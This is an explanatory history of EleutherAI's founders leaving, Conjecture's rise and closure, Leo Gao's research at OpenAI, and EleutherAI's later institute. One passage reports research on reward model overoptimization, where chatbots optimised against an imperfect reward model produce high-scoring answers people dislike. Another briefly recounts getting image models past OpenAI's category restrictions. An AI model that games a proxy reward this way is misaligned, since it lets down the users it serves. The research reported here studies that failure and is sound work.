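# The departure of EleutherAI's founders and the founding of Conjecture by Connor Leahy

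## What was EleutherAI, and why and when did its founders leave?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that studies large language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat platform. They wanted to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI had just unveiled but did not release. For a while in 2021 and 2022, the group's models were the largest of their kind that anyone could download. All three founders then left. Leahy and Black set up Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Gao joined OpenAI. Conjecture wound down in 2026. EleutherAI continues under other leadership and, according to its website, has 15 full- and part-time staff.

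### A public copy of GPT-3

GPT-3's abilities depend on about 175 billion learned numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them by running an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it for another purpose, or examine its internal computations. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. Approved users could send text to the model over the internet and get text back, which was enough for building an app but not much help in finding out why the model produced what it did. OpenAI did not publish the training text either, and EleutherAI (2021), looking back on its first year, complained that the company had been "stingy" even with details about it. EleutherAI's founders wanted to release a model whose weights anyone could download, run and modify.

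The project began almost as a joke. Leahy had read a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible, and he posted about it on the Discord server of another enthusiast, Shawn Presser. Someone replied "this but unironically." Leahy still had free use of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, through a Google research programme he had joined for an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. On 7 July 2020 the group moved to its own server, which they first called LibreAI and soon renamed EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. By their own account they did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

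Nobody at EleutherAI drew a salary. In *EleutherAI*, a paper by members about how the group worked, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall that the early participants were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. There was no formal membership, and anyone could join the server and read nearly every channel, including those where people planned and debugged live projects. A project started when a member wanted to answer a question or build a model. That person usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers if the idea looked promising, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power.

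Donors supplied the computing power, since renting enough machines to train a large model would have cost far more than hobbyists could pay. At first it came from Google's programme. In January 2021 the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would provide enough graphics processors, free of charge, to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, make a compressed version of the model that would be easier to run, and publish the weights.

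The main releases of the founders' time were these:

| Release | What it is | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | A collection of text for training language models | About 800 gigabytes | Turn of 2020–21 |
| GPT-Neo | Two language models | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters | 21 March 2021 |
| GPT-J | A language model | 6 billion parameters | June 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | A language model | 20 billion parameters | 9 February 2022 |

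According to Phang and colleagues, each of these models was the largest public English-language model of GPT-3's general design when it came out. They exclude one larger model, with 11 billion parameters, because it did worse than much smaller ones. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest public English-language model of any design. Still, the group never reached its original target, as 20 billion parameters is roughly a ninth of GPT-3's count. The models compared better with versions of GPT-3 closer to their own size. When Ben Wang announced GPT-J on the server, he rated it about level with OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

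The work was slow and rather haphazard. The two GPT-Neo models sat on members' hard drives for months because the people who had trained them thought of them as practice. A worldwide shortage of graphics processors then delayed GPT-NeoX. When people on the server kept asking for a date, Leahy blamed the hardware and added that "we all do this in our spare time and have dayjobs." Once training began, according to EleutherAI's retrospective on its second year, the team had too little storage set aside for saved copies of the model, so members had to clear space by hand. They forgot more than once, and each time the run crashed. They had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, after training it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it was still improving, so they continued to 400 billion and stopped in late January 2022.

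### From late 2021 to March 2023

By then Leahy and Black had very probably started another organisation. Their departure from EleutherAI took more than a year, though it is commonly dated to 2022, which is a fair shorthand. Sources also differ on when Conjecture was founded. Critics who reviewed the company in 2023 put its founding in late 2021, with a team of four. EleutherAI says it officially launched in March 2022, with three founders and five early employees in a cramped shared office. (The third founder, Gabriel Alfour, came from a cryptocurrency engineering firm, not from EleutherAI.) Conjecture (2022) publicly announced the company on 8 April. The dates are compatible if, as seems fairly safe to infer, the founders began working together in late 2021, opened formally in March and announced the company a few weeks later.

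Black was the technical lead of the GPT-NeoX project. At the start of February 2022, he announced on the EleutherAI server that the 20-billion-parameter model was finished and that the weights would follow in a week. If the late-2021 date is right, he was already building a company elsewhere when EleutherAI's biggest release came out.

*We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the April announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, described the company's founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI "alumni." Leahy's replies in the comments described a much less final break than the word suggests. He wrote that EleutherAI had always been something people did around their jobs, and that nothing had changed except that his own job was now more demanding. He and Black still moderated the server, organised things and helped decide which projects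 to take on, but they had less time. He said he was open to pursuing larger models and that funding might turn up, but that this was no longer a priority and Black had much less time for it than before.

That comment is probably the best marker of the departure. EleutherAI was known for training bigger and bigger public models, and in it the two founders who had driven that work said they had stopped pushing it. They kept their positions for almost another year.

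Leahy also told readers that progress at EleutherAI did not seem to be slowing down. This was wrong, or at least premature. EleutherAI calls April to July 2022 its "identity crisis," a lull so long that members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. It attributes the lull mainly to the exodus of former leaders to their next employers. The members who stayed active were mostly working on projects run by other organisations, and newcomers went where the activity was, which left even less going on at EleutherAI. The founders had turned away just after the group's largest success, and the decline followed, in good part because they and others had gone.

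Leahy and Black's leadership formally ended on 2 March 2023, when EleutherAI published a farewell statement by Leahy and announced that it was becoming a non-profit institute. Leahy wrote that he was stepping down as an organiser and leader, along with Black, to give his full attention to Conjecture, and that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to trusted friends, who were three established members of the group. According to *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, in The Decoder, Stella Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner head of alignment, and Shivanshu Purohit head of engineering.

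Leahy stayed involved with EleutherAI after he stopped running it. The same announcement named him to the new institute's board of directors, alongside the computer scientist Colin Raffel. He appears to have left the board since. The critics of 2023 still placed him on it, but the institute's tax filing for 2024 lists only three voting members: Biderman, Raffel and Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Siviq, a website that profiles non-profits, reproduces the filing. There seems to be no public notice of when or why Leahy left. EleutherAI's *Staff* page, as of December 2026, does not list directors, so the 2024 filing is the latest evidence.

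### Reasons given, and reasons inferred

In his farewell note, Leahy gave alignment as his only reason for leaving. He wrote that AI was advancing rapidly, that "the alignment problem is still far from being solved," and that he was now "needed elsewhere." He made no complaints about EleutherAI, though one would not expect to find any in a farewell note. He credited the group with giving him the skills and friendships for his next steps, and he promised to stay around for chat and advice.

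The reason is at least consistent with what he and the others had been saying for years. In the 2021 retrospective, EleutherAI described safety research as a primary motivation from the start, and its members wrote that building an open GPT-3 had never been their final goal. They saw it as a first step towards research that outsiders could not do without access to a large model. Leahy's interest in alignment therefore doesn't explain why he thought he could no longer work on it well enough inside EleutherAI.

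Leahy had given part of an answer in the April 2022 comments, where a reader asked why Conjecture planned to keep its research private by default when EleutherAI worked in the open. His main concern was infohazards, true information whose spread could cause harm. Here that mostly means findings that would help someone build more powerful AI sooner. He thought that serious alignment work was almost certain to produce such findings, and that a public community has trouble containing them because anyone can be reading when a discovery comes up in conversation. A group that keeps its work private at first has time to think and can still publish later, but publication cannot be undone. He added that EleutherAI had handled the problem remarkably well for a group of its kind.

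People who stayed at EleutherAI made much the same argument, which suggests that Leahy did not come up with it afterward to justify having founded Conjecture. Phang and colleagues, including Biderman and Gao, list it among the drawbacks of working in public. They write that the group could carefully consider the release of a major model, but it could not scrutinize every discussion on the server as closely and had to rely on its members' sense of responsibility.

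Another reason, according mostly to EleutherAI itself, was that its contributors were unpaid. In the retrospective on its second year, EleutherAI half-jokes that Leahy founded Conjecture because he wanted an organisation where he could legally force employees to cover the walls with pictures of geese and to keep infohazards to themselves. More seriously, it explains that Leahy and others had run into bottlenecks, above all that unpaid people will not reliably do boring work, and that the truly hard problems called for "a more structured organization." Phang and colleagues, writing from inside EleutherAI, report that volunteers joined a project enthusiastically and then drifted off, delivered late or did not deliver.

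EleutherAI, not Leahy, made the often-repeated remark that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week was "unsustainable" for most contributors. It said this in March 2023 when explaining why it was becoming an institute with paid staff. The remark fits Leahy's situation, since by his own account he had some kind of day job for most of the group's existence, but he did not give it as his reason for leaving.

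The critics of 2023 went further and wrote that frustration with EleutherAI's lack of organisation was part of what drove Leahy and Black to found Conjecture. They made the remark in passing, while arguing that Conjecture's founders had little experience of scaling up a research organisation, and "frustration" is the critics' own word. The claim is plausible, but it goes somewhat beyond Leahy's public statements from 2022 and 2023, in which he spoke of the group with obvious affection. There is less evidence about Black, because Leahy did the explaining in both years and the farewell covers Black in a single clause.

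The best support for the organisational explanation comes from Biderman, who had no company to justify. EleutherAI records that she eventually concluded, as Leahy had, that the group was too chaotic and could hardly keep people when it taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for free. She turned down offers from AI companies because she did not think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI, and she spent the summer of 2022 on a plan to pay people to do the research in public.

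## What did Leahy and Black try to do at Conjecture, and how did it end?

Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour decided to start a company, sell products, and put the money into alignment research. Biderman later chose to address the problem of unpaid work with a non-profit instead.

Alfour brought the business experience. He developed a programming language right out of university and then founded a software consultancy, according to *Gabriel Alfour*, a profile published by ControlAI, a campaign group he helped to start. He had also run Marigold, a firm of over 30 people that worked on the core software of the Tezos cryptocurrency. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, GPT-3 made him worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and he met Leahy after joining the EleutherAI community.

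### Why a company?

In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the founders argued that a business with products on the market could raise money quickly and still leave them free to expand the research. Few funders gave grants for alignment, while many investors wanted to put money into AI. Appealing to more investors would make it easier for Conjecture to pick ones who supported its mission, and to promise researchers the years of security they needed to develop an idea. As a safeguard, the founders kept complete control of the company.

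Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. They included Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; the investor Daniel Gross; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

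Investors want their money back, and in 2023 two anonymous critics described how this could work against the aims of a company like Conjecture. If it built a successful product on top of a language model, a competitor could copy the product and run it on a better model, such as OpenAI's. To keep up, Conjecture would have to train a state-of-the-art model itself, which would add to the race it wanted to slow, or pay a rival for one, which would help fund that race. The critics pointed to OpenAI, which had started with talk of safety and ended up advancing capabilities much more. But they considered Conjecture a far smaller risk than Anthropic, which was growing faster and selling more.

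One commenter, who had never worked at Conjecture but had talked to people who had, thought this was unfair to the investors. He wrote that individuals who invest their own money often care about more than the return, and that the ones he knew of seemed fairly sympathetic to the mission. Another commenter replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists want profits unless someone shows otherwise. That assumption seems right only as a starting point, but the critics' argument does not depend on hostile investors, because a company with sympathetic investors still has to earn enough to survive.

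### The first research programme

Conjecture's early research was mostly about understanding existing language models. Its most popular piece was *Simulators*, which two people wrote under the shared name janus. Much of the older theory of alignment concerns agents, systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. Janus argued that this is the wrong picture of a model like GPT-3, which is trained to continue text and can continue a physics lecture or a villain's speech without sharing the speaker's goals. Janus called the lecturer and the villain "simulacra," characters that the model produces and that may have goals even if the model does not.

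Black's main contribution was to mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons. Most neurons don't stand for one recognisable thing, and the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things, a problem researchers call polysemanticity. Black, Lee Sharkey and others at Conjecture suggested that the basic units of a network might instead be regions of inputs called polytopes. In the simplest kind of network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. All the inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off form a flat-sided region, or polytope, within which the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The team found less polysemanticity when they looked at polytopes instead of neurons.

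Sharkey also led a short, preliminary study of sparse autoencoders, which address the same problem more directly. The researcher trains a second, smaller-scale network on the first one's internal activity. The second network represents that activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a long list, then reconstructs the original from them. If this works, each feature may mean one thing, even though the neurons do not. The method later became one of the field's main tools, and Gao worked on it at OpenAI.

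Conjecture also had an "epistemology" team, which studied why alignment is hard and how researchers might approach it. Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator meant to help five newcomers develop radically different research agendas. The company lent its legal and financial structure to two training programmes in London and adopted a strict internal policy on infohazards.

The company judged this work more harshly than most outsiders did. In *Conjecture*, a November 2022 retrospective on the first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues wrote that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment. They called the current practical use of polytopes negligible because the idea did not let anyone do anything new. *Simulators* had taken months, and experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models did not find it helpful. Refine had given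 its participants a good grounding in the field but had not produced the new agendas, and Conjecture would not repeat it.

The retrospective also shows that Conjecture had not really followed its own business plan. The founders had first sought money from the established funders of alignment research, which took far more of senior staff's time than they had expected. They had also spent a few months making their research easier for funders to read, which slowed it down. They now thought they should have built products and approached venture capitalists sooner. So by the end of 2022, Conjecture had hardly tested the claim that a company could fund alignment research faster than grants could.

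Conjecture's research teams switched from long projects to short cycles, and the founders thought the interpretability team had learned more in two months of this than in the previous six. The company planned to publish sooner, even if some of the results were "stupid." It also planned to set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, and promised not to build models beyond the state of the art to have something to sell.

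Readers liked the candour but disagreed about the plan. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly supported publishing small, unpolished results because his field was full of questions on which a day's work could make progress. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, wrote that the team had been more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected, but he feared that selling products might be "the beginning of the end." He warned that a product could take three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that the company would lose its focus on alignment in the meantime.

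Conjecture's first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, came out in early 2023. The critics guessed that about a third of the staff were working on products by then. They doubted that Verbalize was more powerful than free alternatives, though they knew of no detailed comparison.

### Cognitive emulation

By then Leahy and Alfour had also changed the research, settling on a single agenda called cognitive emulation, or CoEm, which they presented in early 2023 as a "naive" safety proposal. Conjecture would build systems that people could follow from the start, instead of trying to work out what a powerful model was doing.

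The central idea is that such a system should be bounded, meaning that its builders know the limits of what it can do before they deploy it. Developers of an ordinary large language model mostly discover its abilities by testing it, and they may miss some. Leahy hoped that a system restricted to human-like reasoning steps would be easier to predict, because people have a fair idea of what human reasoning can and cannot do.

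To build one, engineers would divide a task into small pieces of thinking, write down what each piece should do, test it, and then join the pieces together. Some pieces would be conventional code and others neural networks, as long as their behaviour stayed understandable and within limits. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an outside writer's digest of his interviews and essays, the finished system would give its user a causal trace, a record of how it arrived at a result. The user could check this record against what had happened inside the system. A chatbot can also explain its answers, but its explanation is more generated text and may have little to do with how it reached them.

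A hypothetical insurer might want software to assess claims. A chatbot could read the whole file and return a verdict with some plausible reasons. In a CoEm design, one neural network might only extract the date and type of damage from the customer's letter. Ordinary code would find the policy that applied on that date. Another network would judge whether a particular clause covered the damage and mark the words it relied on, and code would calculate the payment. Anyone who doubted the result could inspect and rerun the step that looked wrong. The engineers would treat even a correct answer as a fault if the recorded steps could not explain how the system reached it.

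Conjecture expected that a CoEm would carry out a fixed sequence of steps more reliably than a leading chatbot but might do worse at some creative tasks. Leahy also said that it would not solve alignment. The system would do what its user asked, within known limits, and the user might ask for something harmful. Someone could also remove the limits, or put the system in a loop that let it keep acting on its own.

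The proposal left out the details outsiders most needed to judge it, and commenters asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the plan. Two readers put their questions in a separate post. According to the critics, Conjecture had not answered the commenters by June 2023. The critics blamed its infohazard policy for the lack of detail and suggested showing the plan to a few trusted researchers if it was too dangerous to publish. In 2024 Conjecture described the modular design more fully, but presented it as a research programme rather than an architecture it had shown to be safe.

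Conjecture lost much of its interpretability team over the new agenda, including Sharkey. janus had already left in late 2022. Leahy had meanwhile turned against interpretability research. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that there were serious barriers to mechanistic interpretability making superintelligence safe, and that by default it would probably be "net dangerous." This fits his older worry about infohazards, but it is an odd charge to make against the work on polytopes, which by Conjecture's own account had not yet had any practical use.

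In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour published a roadmap for 2025 and beyond, in which they recast the idea as "cognitive software." They argued that developers, who now grow neural networks from data, should write AI more the way engineers write other software, with specifications, separate modules and tests. They mentioned formal guarantees about a system's behaviour only as a speculative long-term possibility. They also complained of "algorithmic cancer," their term for generated content and recommendation feeds that crowd out what people make, and accused AI companies of lobbying against liability for the harm they cause.

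### The 2023 critique

The two anonymous critics had published their review in June 2023, midway through this change of direction. They thought that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is fairly low in machine learning. They wrote that the posts' assumptions were often unclear and that the evidence looked cherry-picked. They found *Simulators* helpful but not very new, and complained that it gave no rigorous argument for its boldest speculation.

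Conjecture replied that it agreed its output had been weak and had already said so in public, but that the critics were attacking an outdated strategy. The commenter who had defended the investors also defended the research. He argued that Conjecture was looking for rare big successes, so most attempts were bound to fail, and that it had labelled its short reports as preliminary. He knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the work on sparse autoencoders. The critics welcomed this, but asked how anyone could judge such an organisation if not by its output, and thought $10 million and twenty people was a lot for speculative research. The commenter has turned out to be right about sparse autoencoders, at least, though that does not settle whether the research as a whole was worth the money.

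The critics also objected to the pace of hiring. Conjecture had grown from four people to at least 22, mostly during 2022, before it had a research direction that others found promising. They warned that a larger team would be harder to redirect. The commenter pointed out that only about eight people had worked on the public research, so comparisons with much smaller groups were misleading. Still, the loss of the interpretability researchers suggests that changing direction was hard.

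The critics saw a danger in governance arrangements that the founders had presented as a safeguard. The founders held most of the votes, and the infohazard policy divided the staff into projects that might not know of each other. Only Leahy could see everything, so if he led the company in the wrong direction, employees might not know enough to object. The critics proposed giving voting control to an independent board once the company passed a certain valuation. Conjecture's reply did not address this proposal.

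The critics' most serious charges were about candour and relied largely on confidential sources. They wrote that Conjecture had presented itself to investors as more focused on products than it did to alignment funders, and that it had exaggerated its standing in the field to government officials. They also reported claims that its lobbying was reducing goodwill among policymakers. They gave no further details because their sources had asked for confidentiality, and they acknowledged that this made the charges hard to answer, as Conjecture also complained. The commenter had heard nearly the opposite from current and former staff, who said Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so the charges should count as allegations.

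One charge about Leahy's candour can be checked against the public record. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he claimed to have reproduced GPT-2, but his model was weaker than even the smallest official version. He later admitted that his evaluation code was faulty and that he had mixed training data with test data. Conjecture objected that critics were treating mistakes he had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity.

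Conjecture's leaders called the review a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They said most of it drew on confidential discussions with potential funders in August 2022, and that strategic disagreements were turning into attacks on their reputation. They had criticised people in the alignment community for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, which they saw as the companies actually racing to build superintelligence. The critics replied that over 90% of the review came from public information and their own views, and that they shared some of these concerns about other labs. They softened the tone and removed a few details. The commenter eventually accepted that the review's advice against working at Conjecture was appropriate, though he would have worded it differently.

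### The end of the company

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing in an essay called *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, which is separate from the 2022 retrospective. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, the company moved towards products in 2025 and then ended. The digest links that move to a shortage of funding and to commercial competition, but it is a second-hand account of a sentence or two, and it is unclear how much weight Leahy gave each factor.

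If the summary is accurate, the objection to the founding plan was about half right. Commercial pressure does seem to have pulled Conjecture away from its research, as Pace had feared. But there is no sign that it pushed the company into building frontier models, which was the critics' larger worry. Conjecture seems never to have had the kind of commercial success that would have tempted it to build them.

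Leahy concluded from the experience that better technology was not enough. According to the digest's account of the essay, he argued that society's institutions had fallen behind its technology and that he could now do more through politics. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit he had already advised. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, the group calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that exceeds people at virtually all intellectual tasks. In late 2024, Leahy and Alfour had already written *The Compendium*, a long argument against the race to build such systems, with ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and two others.

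Alfour made the same move, probably earlier. He helped Miotti found ControlAI and became an adviser to it while still at Conjecture. In February 2026, he described himself in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) as the originator of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign to warn lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. He argued that most policy groups worry about how to persuade politicians without losing respectability, when most politicians have never heard of the problem.

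Black's work in these years is harder to trace because he wrote less of what the company published. He signed the 2022 retrospective and worked on polytopes. But only Leahy and Alfour signed the cognitive emulation proposal, and Black was not one of the five people who wrote *The Compendium*.

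## Where did Leo Gao and other members go, and what did EleutherAI become?

Leo Gao, the third founder, also left to work on alignment full time, but he went to OpenAI, the company whose decision not to release GPT-3 had given EleutherAI its purpose. EleutherAI's account of April to July 2022 mentions the move but gives no exact date. The group says he went to continue his own alignment research. This fits EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, which describes how alignment grew from a single channel on the server until it preoccupied much of the leadership and all three founders left to pursue it. Gao still joined alignment discussions on the server, and he co-wrote the October 2022 paper about how the group worked.

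### Gao's research at OpenAI

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they would choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. But the reward model predicts human judgement imperfectly, so a chatbot optimised hard enough against it will produce high-scoring answers that people would dislike.

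Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as correct. They used it to label about 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

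They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score continued to climb. To describe the curve, the researchers used a distance, d, between the optimised model and the original. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed this formula:

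R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate at which optimisation helps, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors offset the gain. A similar formula fitted reinforcement learning, with β log d in place of βd.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 6 answers gives a distance of 1 and a gain of 0.75. Picking the best of about 150 gives a distance of 2 and a gain of 1, which is the peak. Picking the best of about 22,000, nearly 150 times as many, gives a distance of 3 and a lower gain of 0.75.

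Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so a developer could roughly predict the effect of using a bigger one. The main limitation is that the experiment measures how far a proxy strays from the gold model, which is also a reward model, and real people might disagree with both.

Gao has since worked largely on interpretability. In 2024 he led *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which applied an autoencoder with 16 million features to GPT-4, using the method Sharkey had tried at Conjecture.

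With an autoencoder, it can be hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network under study and how much from the autoencoder itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks to be simpler from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

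They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the job while everything else stayed frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models of similar ability.

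The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which carries information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to match the closing mark to it.

A harder task was deciding whether to close one square bracket or two at the end of a list. The team found that the model did this by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This implied that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is probably the study's most persuasive result, since the team would have been unlikely to predict a new failure from a mistaken account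 of the circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also concede that freezing the rest of the network is an imperfect test of whether a circuit shows how the model really works. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up by another team, cites a critique on this point entitled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

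In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks against colleagues who have adopted more modest goals. His team hopes to work up to a model about as capable as GPT-3, roughly what EleutherAI set out to give researchers in 2020, but one whose workings they could follow. Gao's sparse training and Leahy's cognitive emulation both assume that it is easier to build an understandable system than to make sense of an opaque one afterwards. Gao's approach has produced working examples, though only tiny ones.

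### Other routes out

Ben Wang, who had announced GPT-J on the server, also joined OpenAI to work on language models. Two other members started their own organisations.

Louis Castricato finished a project on learning from preferences at the end of 2021 and noticed that nobody was building an open counterpart to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model trained with human comparisons. In spring 2022 he set up CarperAI to build one. According to EleutherAI, CarperAI grew within eight months to 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers, and it released trlX, a software library for this kind of training. In October 2022 Phang and colleagues, including Castricato, still described CarperAI as a lab within EleutherAI, but in an announcement the following March, EleutherAI counted it among the groups that had left. The announcement also listed MedARC, which Tanishq Abraham had founded to apply large models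 to biomedicine.

EleutherAI also gained people through BigScience, an international project to build an open language model. Biderman and another member became heavily involved in the project and met Hailey Schoelkopf and Colin Raffel there. Schoelkopf later did much of the work on EleutherAI's next big release, and Raffel joined the organization's board.

### Stability AI and the "split"

Most of the members who knew how to build image generators went to Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. They had become known for getting around OpenAI's restrictions. In July 2021 OpenAI released image models that it considered safe because they could only draw from a fixed list of categories. Within six days, Katherine Crowson had combined them with CLIP, another OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. By steering each picture towards a higher score,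 she could make the models draw whatever a user described.

Stability was a natural next employer. According to Fortune (2024), its founder, Emad Mostaque, presented the company to investors as an open alternative to OpenAI, and it let the new recruits publish their work. Some of them, including Crowson, still collaborated with people at EleutherAI, but image research gradually moved off the server.

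Stability also supported many of the people who stayed. The anonymous critics of 2023 wrote that it directly employed key EleutherAI staff and supplied much of the group's computing power. They compared the employment arrangement to fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation handles the money and payroll of a project that is not a legal entity. EleutherAI gives fewer details but calls Stability's support "critical" to its recovery in late 2022.

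In February 2023 Mostaque said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two," with the people working on capabilities at Stability and those working on alignment at Conjecture. This fairly describes two large groups, but it leaves out Gao and Wang at OpenAI, the groups around Castricato and Abraham, and, most importantly, the people who carried on at EleutherAI. Those who carried on had released a new set of models two months before he spoke, and they announced a research institute a few weeks after. They worked mainly on interpretability, which did not fit his division either, because he had placed alignment at Conjecture. Mostaque may have seen it differently because he was paying some of them.

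### The institute

Biderman planned to revive EleutherAI by getting people to do research on the server again. Newcomers had joined to watch researchers at work and talk to them. She opened a channel for a project of her own, persuaded Crowson and Aran Komatsuzaki to run theirs in public too, and helped past and present contributors find money to work on EleutherAI part time.

When EleutherAI announced the institute in March 2023, it said that over twenty regular contributors were doing research full time. The Decoder reported this as at least twenty full-time employees, which goes further than the announcement. Given Stability's role, some of the twenty may well have had another employer, so the institute's current list of 15 staff doesn't necessarily mean it has shrunk.

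In 2023, the institute's funders were Stability; Hugging Face, which hosts open models; the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda; the design company Canva; and Nat Friedman, who had also invested in Conjecture. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023, also describes a grant that EleutherAI shared with the Canadian institute Mila and the German non-profit LAION for time on the US government's largest supercomputer. Biderman was still executive director then, and the 2024 tax filing lists her as a voting member.

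### From bigger models to better-documented ones

Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and Purohit released on 16 December 2022, best shows the change. It was a set of language models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters, so even the largest was smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. Pythia was valuable because EleutherAI also published copies of each model saved at many points during training, along with the order in which the training text was used.

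A researcher can use these to study questions that can't be studied with only the finished weights, such as why a model memorises some passages word for word. The records show when the model was trained on a given passage, and the researcher can compare copies saved before and after. Comparing models of different sizes shows whether larger ones memorise more.

The team had also saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B during training, which caused several crashes, and offered them to anyone who asked. EleutherAI says it received no serious requests. The later interest in Pythia suggests that researchers wanted a set of comparable models that they could afford to run.

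EleutherAI's interest in evaluation also grew out of the 20-billion-parameter model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that developers often use to compare language models. The usual method checks which letter the model rates most likely, but another checks the written answers, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" rather than "C." In the team's tests, switching to written answers raised scores about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Two laboratories could therefore report very different results for the same model without either making a mistake. EleutherAI says its Evaluation Harness, software that runs such tests consistently, has since become the standard tool for open models. Gao was the first-named author of both the Harness and the Pile, so he left behind much of what the institute later built on.

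The interpretability work included the "tuned lens", a project that volunteers had almost abandoned. A language model processes text in layers, and the tuned lens translates the state of each layer into a guess about the next word, so researchers can see how the prediction develops. Biderman and two others began the project in early 2022. Then one of them started a company, the others were busy, and the work stopped until a newcomer, Nora Belrose, resumed it. By early 2023, nearly a dozen people were writing interpretability papers at EleutherAI.

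More recently, the institute has returned to the problem of training data. The original Pile contained copyrighted books and the subtitles of more than 170,000 YouTube videos, whose creators complained angrily. Biderman told the Senate forum that organisations regularly said they wanted to be more open but feared the legal consequences. In June 2025 EleutherAI and many partners released the Common Pile, about 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for such use. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it that were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. That is good evidence that developers can build a decent small model without unlicensed text, though it does not show that there is enough licensed text for a frontier model.

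### Did the departures cause the change?

EleutherAI's own explanation is that other organisations had started doing its old job. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen into a three-way tie for sixth place among freely available language models, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. In late 2023 Biderman noted that four of the five largest public language models came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia. The institute wrote that it was finally free to do the research it had wanted such models for.

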